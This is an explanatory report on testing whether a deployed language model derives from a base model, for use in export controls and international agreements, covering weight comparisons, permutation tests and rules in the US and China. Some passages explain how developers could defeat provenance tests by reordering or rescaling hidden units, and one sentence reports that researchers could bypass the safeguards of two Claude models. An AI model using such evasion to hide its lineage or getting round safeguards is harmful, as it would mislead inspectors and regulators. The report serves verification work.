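# Verifying which base model a deployed AI system derives from under international agreements

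## What does it mean for one AI model to derive from another?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Models differ mainly in their weights, a very large file of numbers that, for the most advanced models, takes thousands of specialised chips several months to produce. Anyone who has the file can alter it and run the result as a new system, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Model provenance testing is the attempt to establish whether a system was made this way and from which starting model. Companies have wanted such tests mainly to enforce licences. Governments now have reason to want them too, because some export controls and proposed international agreements impose duties tied to particular models, and an inspector may have to decide whether a developer built a deployed system from one of them.

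A derived model is made by modifying the weights of another model, called the base model. The suspect model is the deployed model whose origin is in question. Developers commonly reuse open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, hosts more than two million models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) describes a new layer of developers there who compress, retrain and repackage the major base models for other users.

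### Weights, tokens and the stages of training

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) gives the example "To be or not to", after which nearly all the probability goes to "be". After most sentences, the probability is spread over many tokens. The software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the computation.

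The weights are the multipliers in that computation. The architecture fixes how many weights there are and how the program combines them, layer by layer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, explained in a January 2025 rule (since rescinded) that it singled out the weights because a model without trained weights produces meaningless outputs, even for a buyer who has the architecture and the code.

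A model's weights start as random values. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. A shorter phase of training on selected data often follows. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model (continues training from the existing weights on a smaller set of examples) until it answers questions and follows instructions. At deployment, the operator adds a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message), settings for how the software picks tokens, and often a search component that supplies documents. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of tests of origin, separate these deployment additions from the training steps because the additions change the model's replies but not its weights.

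### Ways to build on a base model

| Route | What the developer does | Does the new model inherit weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the base model further on a small, specialised set of examples | Yes, slightly shifted |
| Continued pretraining | Trains it further on general or specialised text, on a scale nearer to the original run | Yes, though the values can move far |
| Adding an adapter | Freezes the base weights and trains a small set of extra numbers beside them | Yes, unchanged |
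| Quantization | Rounds each weight to fewer bits to save memory | Yes, at lower precision |
| Pruning | Cuts out layers or parts of layers, then usually retrains | Yes, in the parts that remain |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging | Yes, from each contributor |
| Enlarging | Duplicates layers, or copies one block into several parallel "experts" | Yes, sometimes several times over |
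| Distillation | Trains another model on the base model's outputs | No |

Adapters show how little a developer may need to change. In the usual low-rank form, the developer leaves a weight matrix W unchanged, trains two thin matrices A and B, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a short side of 16, A and B together contain about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Developers commonly publish their fine-tunes of large open-weight models as such adapters, according to *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026). An adapter file is useless without its base model.

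Merging gives a model several parents. These normally share an ancestor, because averaging the weights of arbitrary models does not work. *Model Merging* (2026) treats a common base model as a condition of the technique, and all 27 models in one set of its experiments were fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. A merged model therefore normally still has a single base for an inspector to identify, but its immediate parents are harder to determine. *Witness Overlap* (2026) presents a method for ordering the models within a family. The method placed merged models on the correct side of their shared root in more than 95 percent of trials, but the experiment did not identify which models had been merged.

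Inheritance can also be partial. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found layers that Mistral-7B shares with StripedHyena-7B, a model of a different architecture. It also traced each layer of Meta's small Llama 3.2-1B to the layer of Llama 3.1-8B from which Meta had pruned it. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) missed this second relationship. It measures the distance between two models as an angle, from 0 for identical weights to about 1.57 (a right angle) for unrelated ones, and obtained 1.565 for the two Llama models because Meta had followed the pruning with a long distillation. The smaller model still derives from the larger one, since derivation depends on how a developer made a model, not on whether a given test can detect it.

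Distillation trains a model on another model's outputs and does not copy that model's weights, but the model being trained is often built on a different base model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose name includes both origins, got its weights from Alibaba's Qwen and was trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1.

### How much retraining ends descent?

On a strict reading, no amount of further training makes a derived model independent of its base. Zhu and colleagues treat two models as independent only if they began from separate random weights, and further training does not change where a model began. Their example is Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers trained it on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, or 37.5 percent of the number used to train Llama 2. Their test still detected the connection between the two models.

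But the strict reading gives an odd result in another case. Ritch compared two training runs of Pythia-410M, a small research model, that began from the same random weights and used nearly identical text. The distance between them grew from 0 to 1.55 during training, which is almost as far apart as unrelated models are. Yet hardly anyone would say that one derives from the other. Presumably, what matters is inheriting weights that somebody has already paid to train. Shao and colleagues define derivation this way, requiring the suspect model to inherit "a substantial portion" of the source model's learned parameters, though they don't put a number on "substantial".

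Composer 2, a coding model from the company Cursor, shows why the base model's share of computation matters. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor executive said the base accounted for roughly a quarter of the computation that went into Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If so, Cursor used about three times as much computation as Moonshot did. Moonshot said it was proud to see its model "provide the foundation", in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Both descriptions can be accurate, and neither settles whether a duty attached to Kimi K2.5 should also apply to Composer 2.

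A legal definition has to settle when one model derives from another, and drafters have drawn the line in different places. Under the guidelines that the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Composer 2 would be at about nine times that threshold, and Llemma would just pass it if tokens can stand in for compute. The rescinded BIS rule left a retrained open-weight model uncontrolled as long as the extra training stayed within 25 percent of the training operations or 2×10²⁵ operations, whichever was higher. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* count as a derivative any model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like it, although no weights pass between them. A test of origin can supply evidence for any of these definitions, but an inspector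 has to know which one applies before choosing the test.

### What an inspector may have

Researchers sort tests by how much of the suspect model the tester can access. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the common labels black-box, grey-box and white-box. Roughly, a black-box tester sees only the model's replies, a grey-box tester also sees some internal information, and a white-box tester has the full weights.

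With interface access, the inspector can only send prompts and read the replies. The replies depend on the system prompt, the search component and the sampling settings as well as the weights, so an operator can change the replies without changing the model. Some interfaces also return token probabilities, which are much more informative because a single query then shows how likely the model is to produce each of many possible continuations, rather than just one sample. An inspector who gets only replies can estimate the probabilities by sending the same prompt many times.

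With access to the weights, an inspector can compare them directly, run the model on any input without the operator's additions, and read the intermediate values it computes. A developer with a secret model will least want to grant this kind of access.

Training records are a different kind of evidence because they concern the base model rather than the suspect. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) take a transcript of the base model's training examples, in the order they were used, and look for traces of that order in the suspect model's token probabilities. Normally only the base model's developer can provide this transcript. The other tests depend on the developer to a lesser degree, since they compare the two models and the inspector needs some form of access to both if the base model is secret too.

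### A test of origin as a statistical test

Two unrelated models will agree on many things because both have learned from human text. A statistical test for derivation therefore starts from the null hypothesis that two developers trained the models independently, from separate random starts. The p-value is the probability, if that hypothesis is true, of a similarity at least as great as the one observed. A small p-value is evidence against independence. It is not the probability that the models are independent, which also depends on how plausible a connection was beforehand.

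An invented example, patterned on the method of Nikolić and colleagues, shows the mechanics. An inspector suspects that a chatbot, Heron, derives from a base model, Alder. She sends both models 20 prompts that leave many continuations open and compares the first token of each reply. She has already found that unrelated control models agree with Heron on about a quarter of such prompts, so coincidence should produce about five matches. She counts 12. If each prompt has an independent one-in-four chance of a match, the p-value is

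p = Σ C(20, k) · 0.25ᵏ · 0.75²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 12 to 20, ≈ 0.0009.

Suppose she reports a match whenever p falls below 0.01. With 20 prompts, that requires agreement on at least 11, which an unrelated model would reach about 4 times in 1,000. This error is a false match, in which the test reports that a model is derived when it is not. The opposite error is a missed match, in which the test fails to detect a derived model. If heavy fine-tuning has reduced Heron's agreement with Alder to half of the prompts, Heron will fall short of 11 agreements 59 percent of the time. Using more prompts reduces this risk. With 200 prompts, the threshold is about 66 agreements, and a model that agrees half the time will almost always reach it.

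Using more prompts does not correct a bad baseline, and it can make a false match more likely. Suppose Heron's developer trained it from scratch, but on much the same text as Alder, so that the two agree on 40 percent of prompts despite sharing no weights. The rate of false matches is then about 13 percent with 20 prompts and about 98 percent with 200. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the inspector tested the null hypothesis that the two models agree at the rate of her controls, when she wanted to test whether Heron was trained independently of Alder. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a base model and its actual derivatives.

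One way out is to rely on something in the base model's training that was random, and that an independent model therefore cannot reflect except by luck. Kuditipudi and colleagues use the shuffled order of the training data. Zhu and colleagues use the arbitrary numbering of the units inside each layer, which goes back to the random starting weights. In either case the tester computes a similarity score, recomputes it for m random reshuffles of the order or the numbering, and takes

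p = (1 + number of reshuffles that score at least as high) / (m + 1).

If none of 999 reshuffles reaches the real score, p is 0.001. The result does not depend on what text either developer used. Zhu and colleagues point out that it also requires no trust in the owner of the suspect model, because the guarantee against false matches depends only on how the first model was produced. The test has no such guarantee against missed matches. An owner who copies the weights and then renumbers the units can defeat the simplest version of their test.

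The threshold for declaring a match should depend on the harm that false and missed matches would do. Nikolić and colleagues note that a company may start legal action over a false match or keep running a defective model after a missed one. Between states, a false match could lead to a public accusation of cheating. The threshold should also depend on the number of comparisons. An inspector who checks one suspect model against 100 unrelated base models at the 0.01 level should expect about one false match, and so needs a stricter threshold.

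### Same model, derived model, or trained on its answers

A sound test can mislead an inspector who uses it to answer the wrong question. Shao and colleagues describe tests for whether two models are the same, which check whether two samples of replies could have come from one distribution. These tests suit a customer who wants to know if a provider has quietly swapped the model. A fine-tuned copy should fail such a test even though it derives from the original, so failure is not evidence against descent.

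Rejecting the hypothesis that two models are independent does not quite establish that one derives from the other, because both may have been fine-tuned separately from a common ancestor. A distance between weights also cannot show which of two related models came first, since it is the same in both directions. Ritch's measure has this limit. An inspector needs release dates, training records or a separate test of direction to complete the case.

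A distilled model is one trained on another model's answers. Zhu and colleagues count it as independent because it has its own random start, while a test that looks only at replies may well report a match. Both methods are working as intended. Distillation leaves its own kind of traces, and an inspector with only interface access could mistake them for a violation of an agreement that restricts only the copying of weights.

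## Which export controls and proposed agreements depend on a model's origin?

Export controls are laws that require a licence before anyone sends a listed item abroad. Officials can usually classify a physical item by measuring it. Model weights are harder to classify because some rules make a model's legal status depend on its history, and two files that look and perform alike can have different histories. The United States introduced such a rule in January 2025, and China proposed controls in October 2026 that could have a similar effect. Between those dates, the US government briefly placed export controls on two named models.

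### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) says it contained the first export controls on AI models. The rule added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the BIS control list, covering the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination. BIS planned to approve most applications for 18 allied destinations and refuse most others, reasoning that further copying would be difficult to stop once weights had leaked.

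An operation is one step of arithmetic. The count included pretraining and all later training, but not data collection. For a simple network with N weights and D training examples, BIS put the total at 6ND, because each example takes two operations per weight to process and four more to calculate the adjustments. By that formula, a model that uses all of its 500 billion weights for every token reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 33 trillion tokens. An inspector with the file can count the weights, but she would need training records or a good estimate to know the number of tokens.

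Published weights were exempt because US export rules generally do not cover published technology. BIS also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. A developer could claim either exemption without explaining where the model came from.

Origin mattered for closed models built on open-weight ones, which the control did not cover if their further training stayed within the higher of BIS's two limits. The control's text sets the fixed limit at 2.5×10²⁵ operations, although BIS's introduction gives 2×10²⁵. The other limit was 25 percent of the operations needed to match the most advanced open-weight model, so neither limit depended on the size of the base model. Cursor's Composer 2 was heavily retrained, but it could still have stayed outside the control if that retraining took less than 2.5×10²⁵ operations.

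Suppose the best open-weight model took 9×10²⁵ operations to train, and this is also the reference figure. One company fine-tunes it with another 2×10²⁵ operations and keeps the result secret. A second company trains a secret model from scratch with 1.1×10²⁶ operations. The totals are the same and the two models might perform equally well, but only the second company needs a licence. To enforce this difference, an inspector would have to establish that the first model descends from the open-weight one and that the further training stayed within the limit. A test of origin could help establish descent, but it would not measure the further training.

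The rule also covered closed models trained abroad if the developer had used chips subject to US export rules. BIS specified that such a model remained covered after fine-tuning or quantization. This applied even if the further training was done on other chips. An inspector would therefore have had to link the suspect model to an earlier one and then show which chips had been used to train that earlier model.

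Under the guidelines for approved data centre operators in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an operator outside the allied group could fine-tune a controlled model without further permission only if the fine-tuning took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. The limit therefore depended on the identity of the base model, and an operator could have raised it by naming a model that took more operations to train.

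BIS also tried to account for distillation. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations involved unpublished text generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that text. If the weights of the generating model were unpublished too, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. Take a model trained with 2×10²⁵ operations, 30 percent of them on the answers of a closed model that had itself taken 9×10²⁵. The total is at least 1.1×10²⁶, above the threshold. Had the share been 8 percent, the developer would have counted only the 2×10²⁵. An inspector would have had to identify the source of the training text and estimate its share, which a comparison of weights cannot do. (Distillation remains a concern for US officials, who issued an advisory about it in September 2026.)

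Nobody ever had to prove any of this. The licence requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation issued in November 2026, completed the rescission and confirms that the government never enforced the earlier rule. It also restricts the supply of chips to overseas data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Its licence requirements depend on who controls the customer and where the chips are going, so an inspector would check ownership records and shipments.

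### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, requiring a licence for any export of Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including access by a foreign national inside the United States. A US company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit unknown software flaws, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

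Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Officials feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

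Both grounds were open to challenge. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had not previously treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority.

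Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce might defend the order by arguing that access to a model amounts to releasing it, because users can train another model on its answers, a process called distillation. The essay finds this argument weak because BIS does not treat merely potential access to technology as a release. BIS rules on releases to foreign nationals also exclude compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If a court accepted the argument anyway, an investigator might have to show that a foreign model had learned from Claude's answers, even though no weights had crossed a border.

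The letter apparently left open whether the controls covered derived models. The wording that Harvard Law Review quotes applies to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", and neither the essay nor Mayer Brown's analysis mentions any provision for fine-tuned or compressed versions. One reasonable argument for including them is that a lightly fine-tuned copy has nearly the same weights and probably the same ability to find software flaws, so excluding it would defeat the purpose of the order. The argument against is that a letter of this kind tells one company which exports need a licence, and BIS had written fine-tuning and quantization into a control in 2025, so it could have done so here.

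The government's later letters also identified the models by name. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, after considering "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown points out that he did not do the same for Fable 5. Four days later he withdrew the requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models", as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls ended after 18 days, before anyone had to answer the question about derived models.

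While the order was in force, Anthropic could show compliance by keeping its service switched off. An inspector would have needed a test of origin only if someone else had been running a copy, for instance from stolen weights. The inspector would then have had to show either that the suspect model was Fable 5 or Mythos 5, or that it derived from one of them and the order covered derivatives. This would have required Anthropic's help, since only Anthropic could supply the original weights for comparison.

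A future control might use technical thresholds again. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the models of concern by their parameters and put them in a temporary category of its control list. An inspector would then not have to argue about names, but would still have to determine whether the operations used to train a base model count toward the total for a model derived from it.

### China's Announcement No. 48

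On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The draft thresholds for large models are 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters (weights) or a position in the global top ten. China's Ministry of Commerce published the proposal as Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), and the public had until 15 November to comment.

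These thresholds require different evidence. An inspector can count parameters in the weights file, and a ranking depends on the model's performance. But she needs the model's history to establish the number of operations, so its origin may matter for that threshold. If a developer prunes a model from 2.1 trillion parameters to 1.9 trillion, the smaller model falls below the size threshold. Whether it remains above the operations threshold depends on whether the larger model's training counts towards its total.

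The draft also excludes technology that has already entered the public domain, for example through open-source release or academic publication. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this could be a large exclusion. It clearly covers published models, but it is less clear whether it covers a secret model built on a published one, because the announcement has no equivalent of the American limit on further training. A company could argue that it is exporting public technology with minor changes, and an official might reply that the changes themselves are the technology being exported. To settle the matter, an inspector would first have to verify that the secret model derives from the published one, and then judge how much the company had added.

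China's Ministry of Commerce requires companies to register before they export any of the listed technologies, including exports they have begun but not completed. This requirement took effect on the day of the announcement and applies until the revised catalogue comes into force. A company must register when it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The company must state on the form who is sending and receiving the technology, its destination and purpose, and the value of the export.

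On a plain reading of these triggers, a Chinese company that lets a foreign customer install a secret model on the customer's own servers would have to register, since the customer needs a licence to use the technology. A foreign user who only sends prompts to a server in China fits none of the named cases, although the US letter of June treated such access as an export. If the Chinese rules keep this distinction, an inspector would want to know where the weights are stored as well as where they came from.

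### Proposed international agreements

The best-known proposals for an international agreement would limit computation. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI, published a draft agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training above 10²³. States would verify compliance mainly by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. Inspectors would look for hidden chips or undeclared training runs, and for most purposes they would not need to know which base model a system derives from.

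The lower limit on post-training could be an exception. Suppose an inspector learns that a developer used 5×10²³ operations to produce a model. The run is below the general limit if the developer began with random weights, but if it began with an existing trained model, the run may count as post-training and be five times the post-training limit. Records from the data centre might show how much computation took place but not which weights the developer started from, and a test of origin could then establish this.

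*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines several possible agreements. It assumes that states will be tempted to cheat and to steal information during inspections. Theft is a serious problem for a test of origin that requires model weights, because an inspector who can compare two secret files may also be able to copy them. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have long faced a similar conflict between verifying compliance and protecting secrets.

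### Two incentives to lie

Regulators have not reported any company lying about a model's origin to get around these rules. But the wording of the rules suggests that a company could benefit from lying, and that which lie would help depends on the rule. The table sets out this inference.

| Rule or proposal | What an inspector would have to establish | Lie that could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule: exemption for models built on open weights | The model descends from a published one, with limited further training | Claiming descent from an open-weight model |
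| Diffusion Rule: total operations | The model inherits weights, or a large share of its training text, from a closed model | Denying the connection |
| US letters of June 2026 | The deployed model is Fable 5 or Mythos 5, or perhaps derives from one | Denying the connection |
| Announcement No. 48: public technology | The exported technology is not already public | Claiming that the model is essentially an open-weight one |
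| MIRI draft: post-training limit | The developer started from an existing model | Claiming to have started from random weights |

Exemptions for public models give companies a reason to lie about a model's origin. A company that trained a secret model from scratch could avoid needing a licence by claiming it had only fine-tuned an open-weight one. Under the Diffusion Rule, it would also have had to understate the amount of further training. Tech Brew reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models also leaves out open-weight models, although companies have much less reason to lie when the review is voluntary.

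Controls on particular models give a company a reason to falsely deny that its system derives from one of them. Thresholds that add a base model's training to the total do the same, because a company that conceals a heavily trained base model can report only the small amount of training it did itself.

The same test may serve in both situations, but its errors have different consequences in each. A missed match helps someone who denies descent, so they have a reason to alter the weights until the test fails. A company that falsely claims descent needs a false match, or needs to put enough of the open-weight model into its own to create a real one. An honest company could be accused of using a controlled model because of a false match, or lose an exemption it deserves because of a missed one. Ritch's measure failed to connect Llama 3.2-1B with the larger model from which Meta had made it,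 so an inspector who relied on that measure alone would have rejected a true claim.

The inspector's access is also likely to differ depending on what the company claims. A company that wants an exemption has a reason to let her examine its weights, and she can download the open-weight model for comparison. When a company denies using a controlled model, she may have only interface access to its model, and she also needs help from the controlled model's developer. A rule could therefore reasonably require a company to prove descent whenever it claims an exemption, and deny the exemption if the company withholds its weights. Requiring a company to prove that its model does not descend from a secret one would be much harder to justify, since the company cannot make the comparison itself.

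A company running a modified copy of a stolen model might say it built the system on Qwen, both to hide the theft and to claim an exemption for open-weight descendants. An inspector can check this statement without seeing the stolen model's original weights. If a test that normally detects light fine-tuning finds no connection to Qwen, she has good reason to doubt the company's account, though she still does not know which model it used.

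## Can a comparison of weights show common origin?

An inspector who can read two models' weights can usually tell whether they share an origin, even after hundreds of billions of tokens of further training. But comparing the weights number by number is not enough, because a developer can rearrange a model's weights without changing any of its answers. Most research on weight tests is aimed at solving this problem.

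### Why unrelated models end up far apart

The simplest measure is cosine similarity. Write the weights of each model as one long list, a and b. Multiply the entries that share a position, add up the products and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 for lists that are identical up to scale, near 0 for unrelated lists, and −1 for exact opposites.

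Suppose one layer of Alder, the invented base model, has two hidden units (intermediate values that the layer computes), each with two inputs. The first unit has weights 2 and 1 and the second has −1 and 2, so the list is (2, 1, −1, 2). The developer of Heron, the invented chatbot, fine-tunes Alder and gets (2.1, 0.9, −1.0, 2.1). The products of matching weights add up to 10.3, the lists' lengths are √10 and √10.63, and the cosine is 0.999.

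The cosine similarity between two unrelated lists of n random numbers centred on zero is typically about 1/√n. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which has 16.8 million entries, that is about 0.0002. Training moves both models far from their random starting weights, but the tenth hidden unit of one model does not correspond to the tenth of the other, so there is little reason to expect their weights to agree position by position. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model's weights and usually changes them only slightly.

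*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the weights of several models had moved from those of Meta's Llama 2-7B. The cosine similarity was 0.9985 for Vicuna, a chatbot trained on a further 370 million tokens, and still rounded to 1 for Meditron, a medical model trained on a further 48 billion. It was 0.686 for CodeLlama, which Meta trained on another 500 billion tokens, mostly of code.

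In practice, unrelated models don't always score close to zero. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports scores of 0.089 between Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, an independent model with the same architecture, and 0.158 between Llama 3 and Mistral. Tong and colleagues trained two small unrelated models that scored about 0.3 against their reference model. A raw similarity score therefore means little until the inspector knows how unrelated models of the same design score. This also matters in the public disputes over the Pangu and Solar models.

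### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

Suppose Heron's developer swaps the two hidden units, so the list becomes (−1.0, 2.1, 2.1, 0.9). Heron's cosine with Alder drops from 0.999 to −0.02, but Heron still gives exactly the same answers if the developer also swaps the weights that carry the units' values onward. Each such layer in Llama 2-7B has 11,008 hidden units, which a developer can arrange in roughly 10³⁹⁷⁰⁰ ways.

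He can also rescale the weights. In some architectures, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the model's answers unchanged. Researchers call these changes symmetries of the network.

Thakur and Khoury reordered the hidden units in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 and compared each with its base model before and after the change. The cosine similarity fell by 0.93 to 0.99, which removed nearly all the evidence of a connection.

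One remedy is to compare a quantity that does not change when a layer's hidden units are reordered or rescaled. The product W_out·W_in is such a quantity, where W_in is the matrix of weights going into the units and W_out is the matrix of weights coming out. If the matrix P reorders the units, W_in becomes P·W_in and W_out becomes W_out·Pᵀ. Their product is W_out·Pᵀ·P·W_in, which equals W_out·W_in because Pᵀ·P is the identity matrix. Rescaling cancels in the same way.

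Thakur and Khoury's score uses this product. It first subtracts the average of the diagonal entries from each diagonal entry, because training tends to produce a similar diagonal in unrelated models. It then takes the cosine between the results for the two models and averages it over the layers. Llama 2-7B's chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna 0.996 and CodeLlama 0.336, while seven independent models of the same shape scored 0.0004 or less. In tests on small GPT-2 models, removing 70 percent of the weights lowered the score only to 0.855. The method cannot compare models that differ in depth or width.

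The score may also be easier to defeat than Thakur and Khoury suggest. A model's layers pass a shared list of values from one to the next, 4,096 of them in Llama 2-7B, and the order of this list is arbitrary too. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that rotating the list would destroy their signal, but argue that learned scaling factors in ordinary models prevent such rotations. Those factors don't prevent a plain reordering. Zhu and colleagues describe how a developer can reorder the scaling factors along with everything else without changing the outputs. This reordering would scramble the rows and columns of the product matrix, so an inspector would need to undo it before using the score.

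An older method, HuRef, also compares products of weight matrices. Another, the parameter distribution fingerprint, compares models by how widely their attention weights (which control how a model combines information from different tokens) vary in each layer. Shao and colleagues tested both on LeafBench, a benchmark of 149 model instances. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, was 0.994 for HuRef and 0.995 for the fingerprint. With the threshold set to allow 1 percent false matches, HuRef detected 94 percent of derived models and the fingerprint detected 99 percent.

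The profile is less dependable than its benchmark result suggests. Tong and colleagues trained two small models from different random starts, then continued training the second on children's stories. The profile gave this unrelated pair a similarity of 0.950. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models and found that the profile did not cleanly separate pairs of different-sized models in one series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, from pairs of models by different developers. Their own score separates them better. But models in a series can resemble each other because one company used the same recipe, so even a correct "same series" result does not show that either model inherited weights.

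### The permutation test

The arbitrary order of hidden units makes raw cosine unreliable, but the permutation test of Zhu and colleagues depends on it. Applied to weights, the reshuffling outlined earlier has four steps:

1. Choose a similarity score. One of theirs is the distance between the two models' weights, added up over the layers, with a minus sign so that closer models score higher.
2. Compute the score for the two models as they stand.
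3. Reorder the first model's hidden units at random, adjust the connecting weights so that its outputs stay the same, and compute the score again. Repeat this T times.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of permuted scores at least as large as the observed one) / (T + 1).

Suppose an inspector compares Alder with Heron and sets T to 999. If the two models are unrelated, 412 shuffled versions of Alder might be at least as close to Heron as the real one, which would give p = 0.413.

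The test assumes that Alder's random starting weights and training procedure treated all hidden units alike. Standard methods meet this condition, although a developer could break it by giving each unit a learning rate that depends on its position. If the assumption holds, Alder's units were no more likely to end up in their real order than in any other. The real score for an unrelated Heron is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Zhu and colleagues break ties at random to make these probabilities exactly equal, while the formula above counts every tie against a match and is slightly more cautious.

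With 999 shuffles, p can never fall below 0.001, however similar the models are. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) notes the same limit for a permutation test that looks for exam questions in training data. Zhu and colleagues ran only 99 shuffles to save computation, so their lowest possible p was 0.01. An inspector who compares a suspect with 100 base models and wants at most a 1 percent chance of any false match can accept a match only if p is 0.0001 or lower. That takes at least 9,999 shuffles per candidate, and each shuffle requires comparing billions of weights.

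Zhu and colleagues avoid the shuffling with a second version. For each hidden unit in a layer of the first model, a matching algorithm finds the most similar unit in the second, using each unit only once. In a related pair, unit 1 should match unit 1, unit 2 should match unit 2, and so on. The tester measures how closely the matching follows this order with Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

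Here h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between a unit's position and that of its partner. For five units, r is 0.9 if they match partners 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, in that order, and −0.2 if they match 4, 1, 5, 3 and 2. A standard formula converts r into a p-value for the layer, and Fisher's method combines the layers by adding the logarithms of their p-values. With thousands of units per layer and 32 layers, the combined p-value can be extremely small.

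Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. The shuffling version of the test gave its lowest possible p-value, 0.01, for all 69 related pairs. The matching version gave p-values of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less, the smallest the software could represent. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected.

They also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. After 18 billion tokens, the matching version of the test gave p = 0.82, so the shared data had not produced a false match. Among larger models, the test connected Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2-70B. It found no connection between Llama 2-70B and Llama 3.1-70B (p = 0.57), although Meta developed both.

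### Reordered models and altered architectures

Both versions fail if someone fine-tunes a model and then shuffles its hidden units. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a third test based on how hidden units work in most current language models. Each unit has two sets of incoming weights, called gate and up, and the layer multiplies their results together. Anyone who reorders the units must reorder both sets in the same way, or the model stops working.

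The tester runs the same text through both models and records the gate and up values of every unit. She matches the two models' units by their gate values, matches them again by their up values, and compares the two matchings. If Heron is a shuffled copy of Alder, both matchings recover the same shuffle. If the models are unrelated, each matching is more or less arbitrary, so the two differ.

This test has no mathematical guarantee against false matches. In practice, its outputs for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly, while its output for every related pair was at most about 10⁻³⁰⁸. The test also worked after a fairly severe alteration. Zhu and colleagues replaced each of Vicuna's 32 layers of this kind in turn with a randomly initialised layer twice as wide, and trained the replacement to imitate the original. The weakest result for any replaced layer was about 10⁻²⁶.

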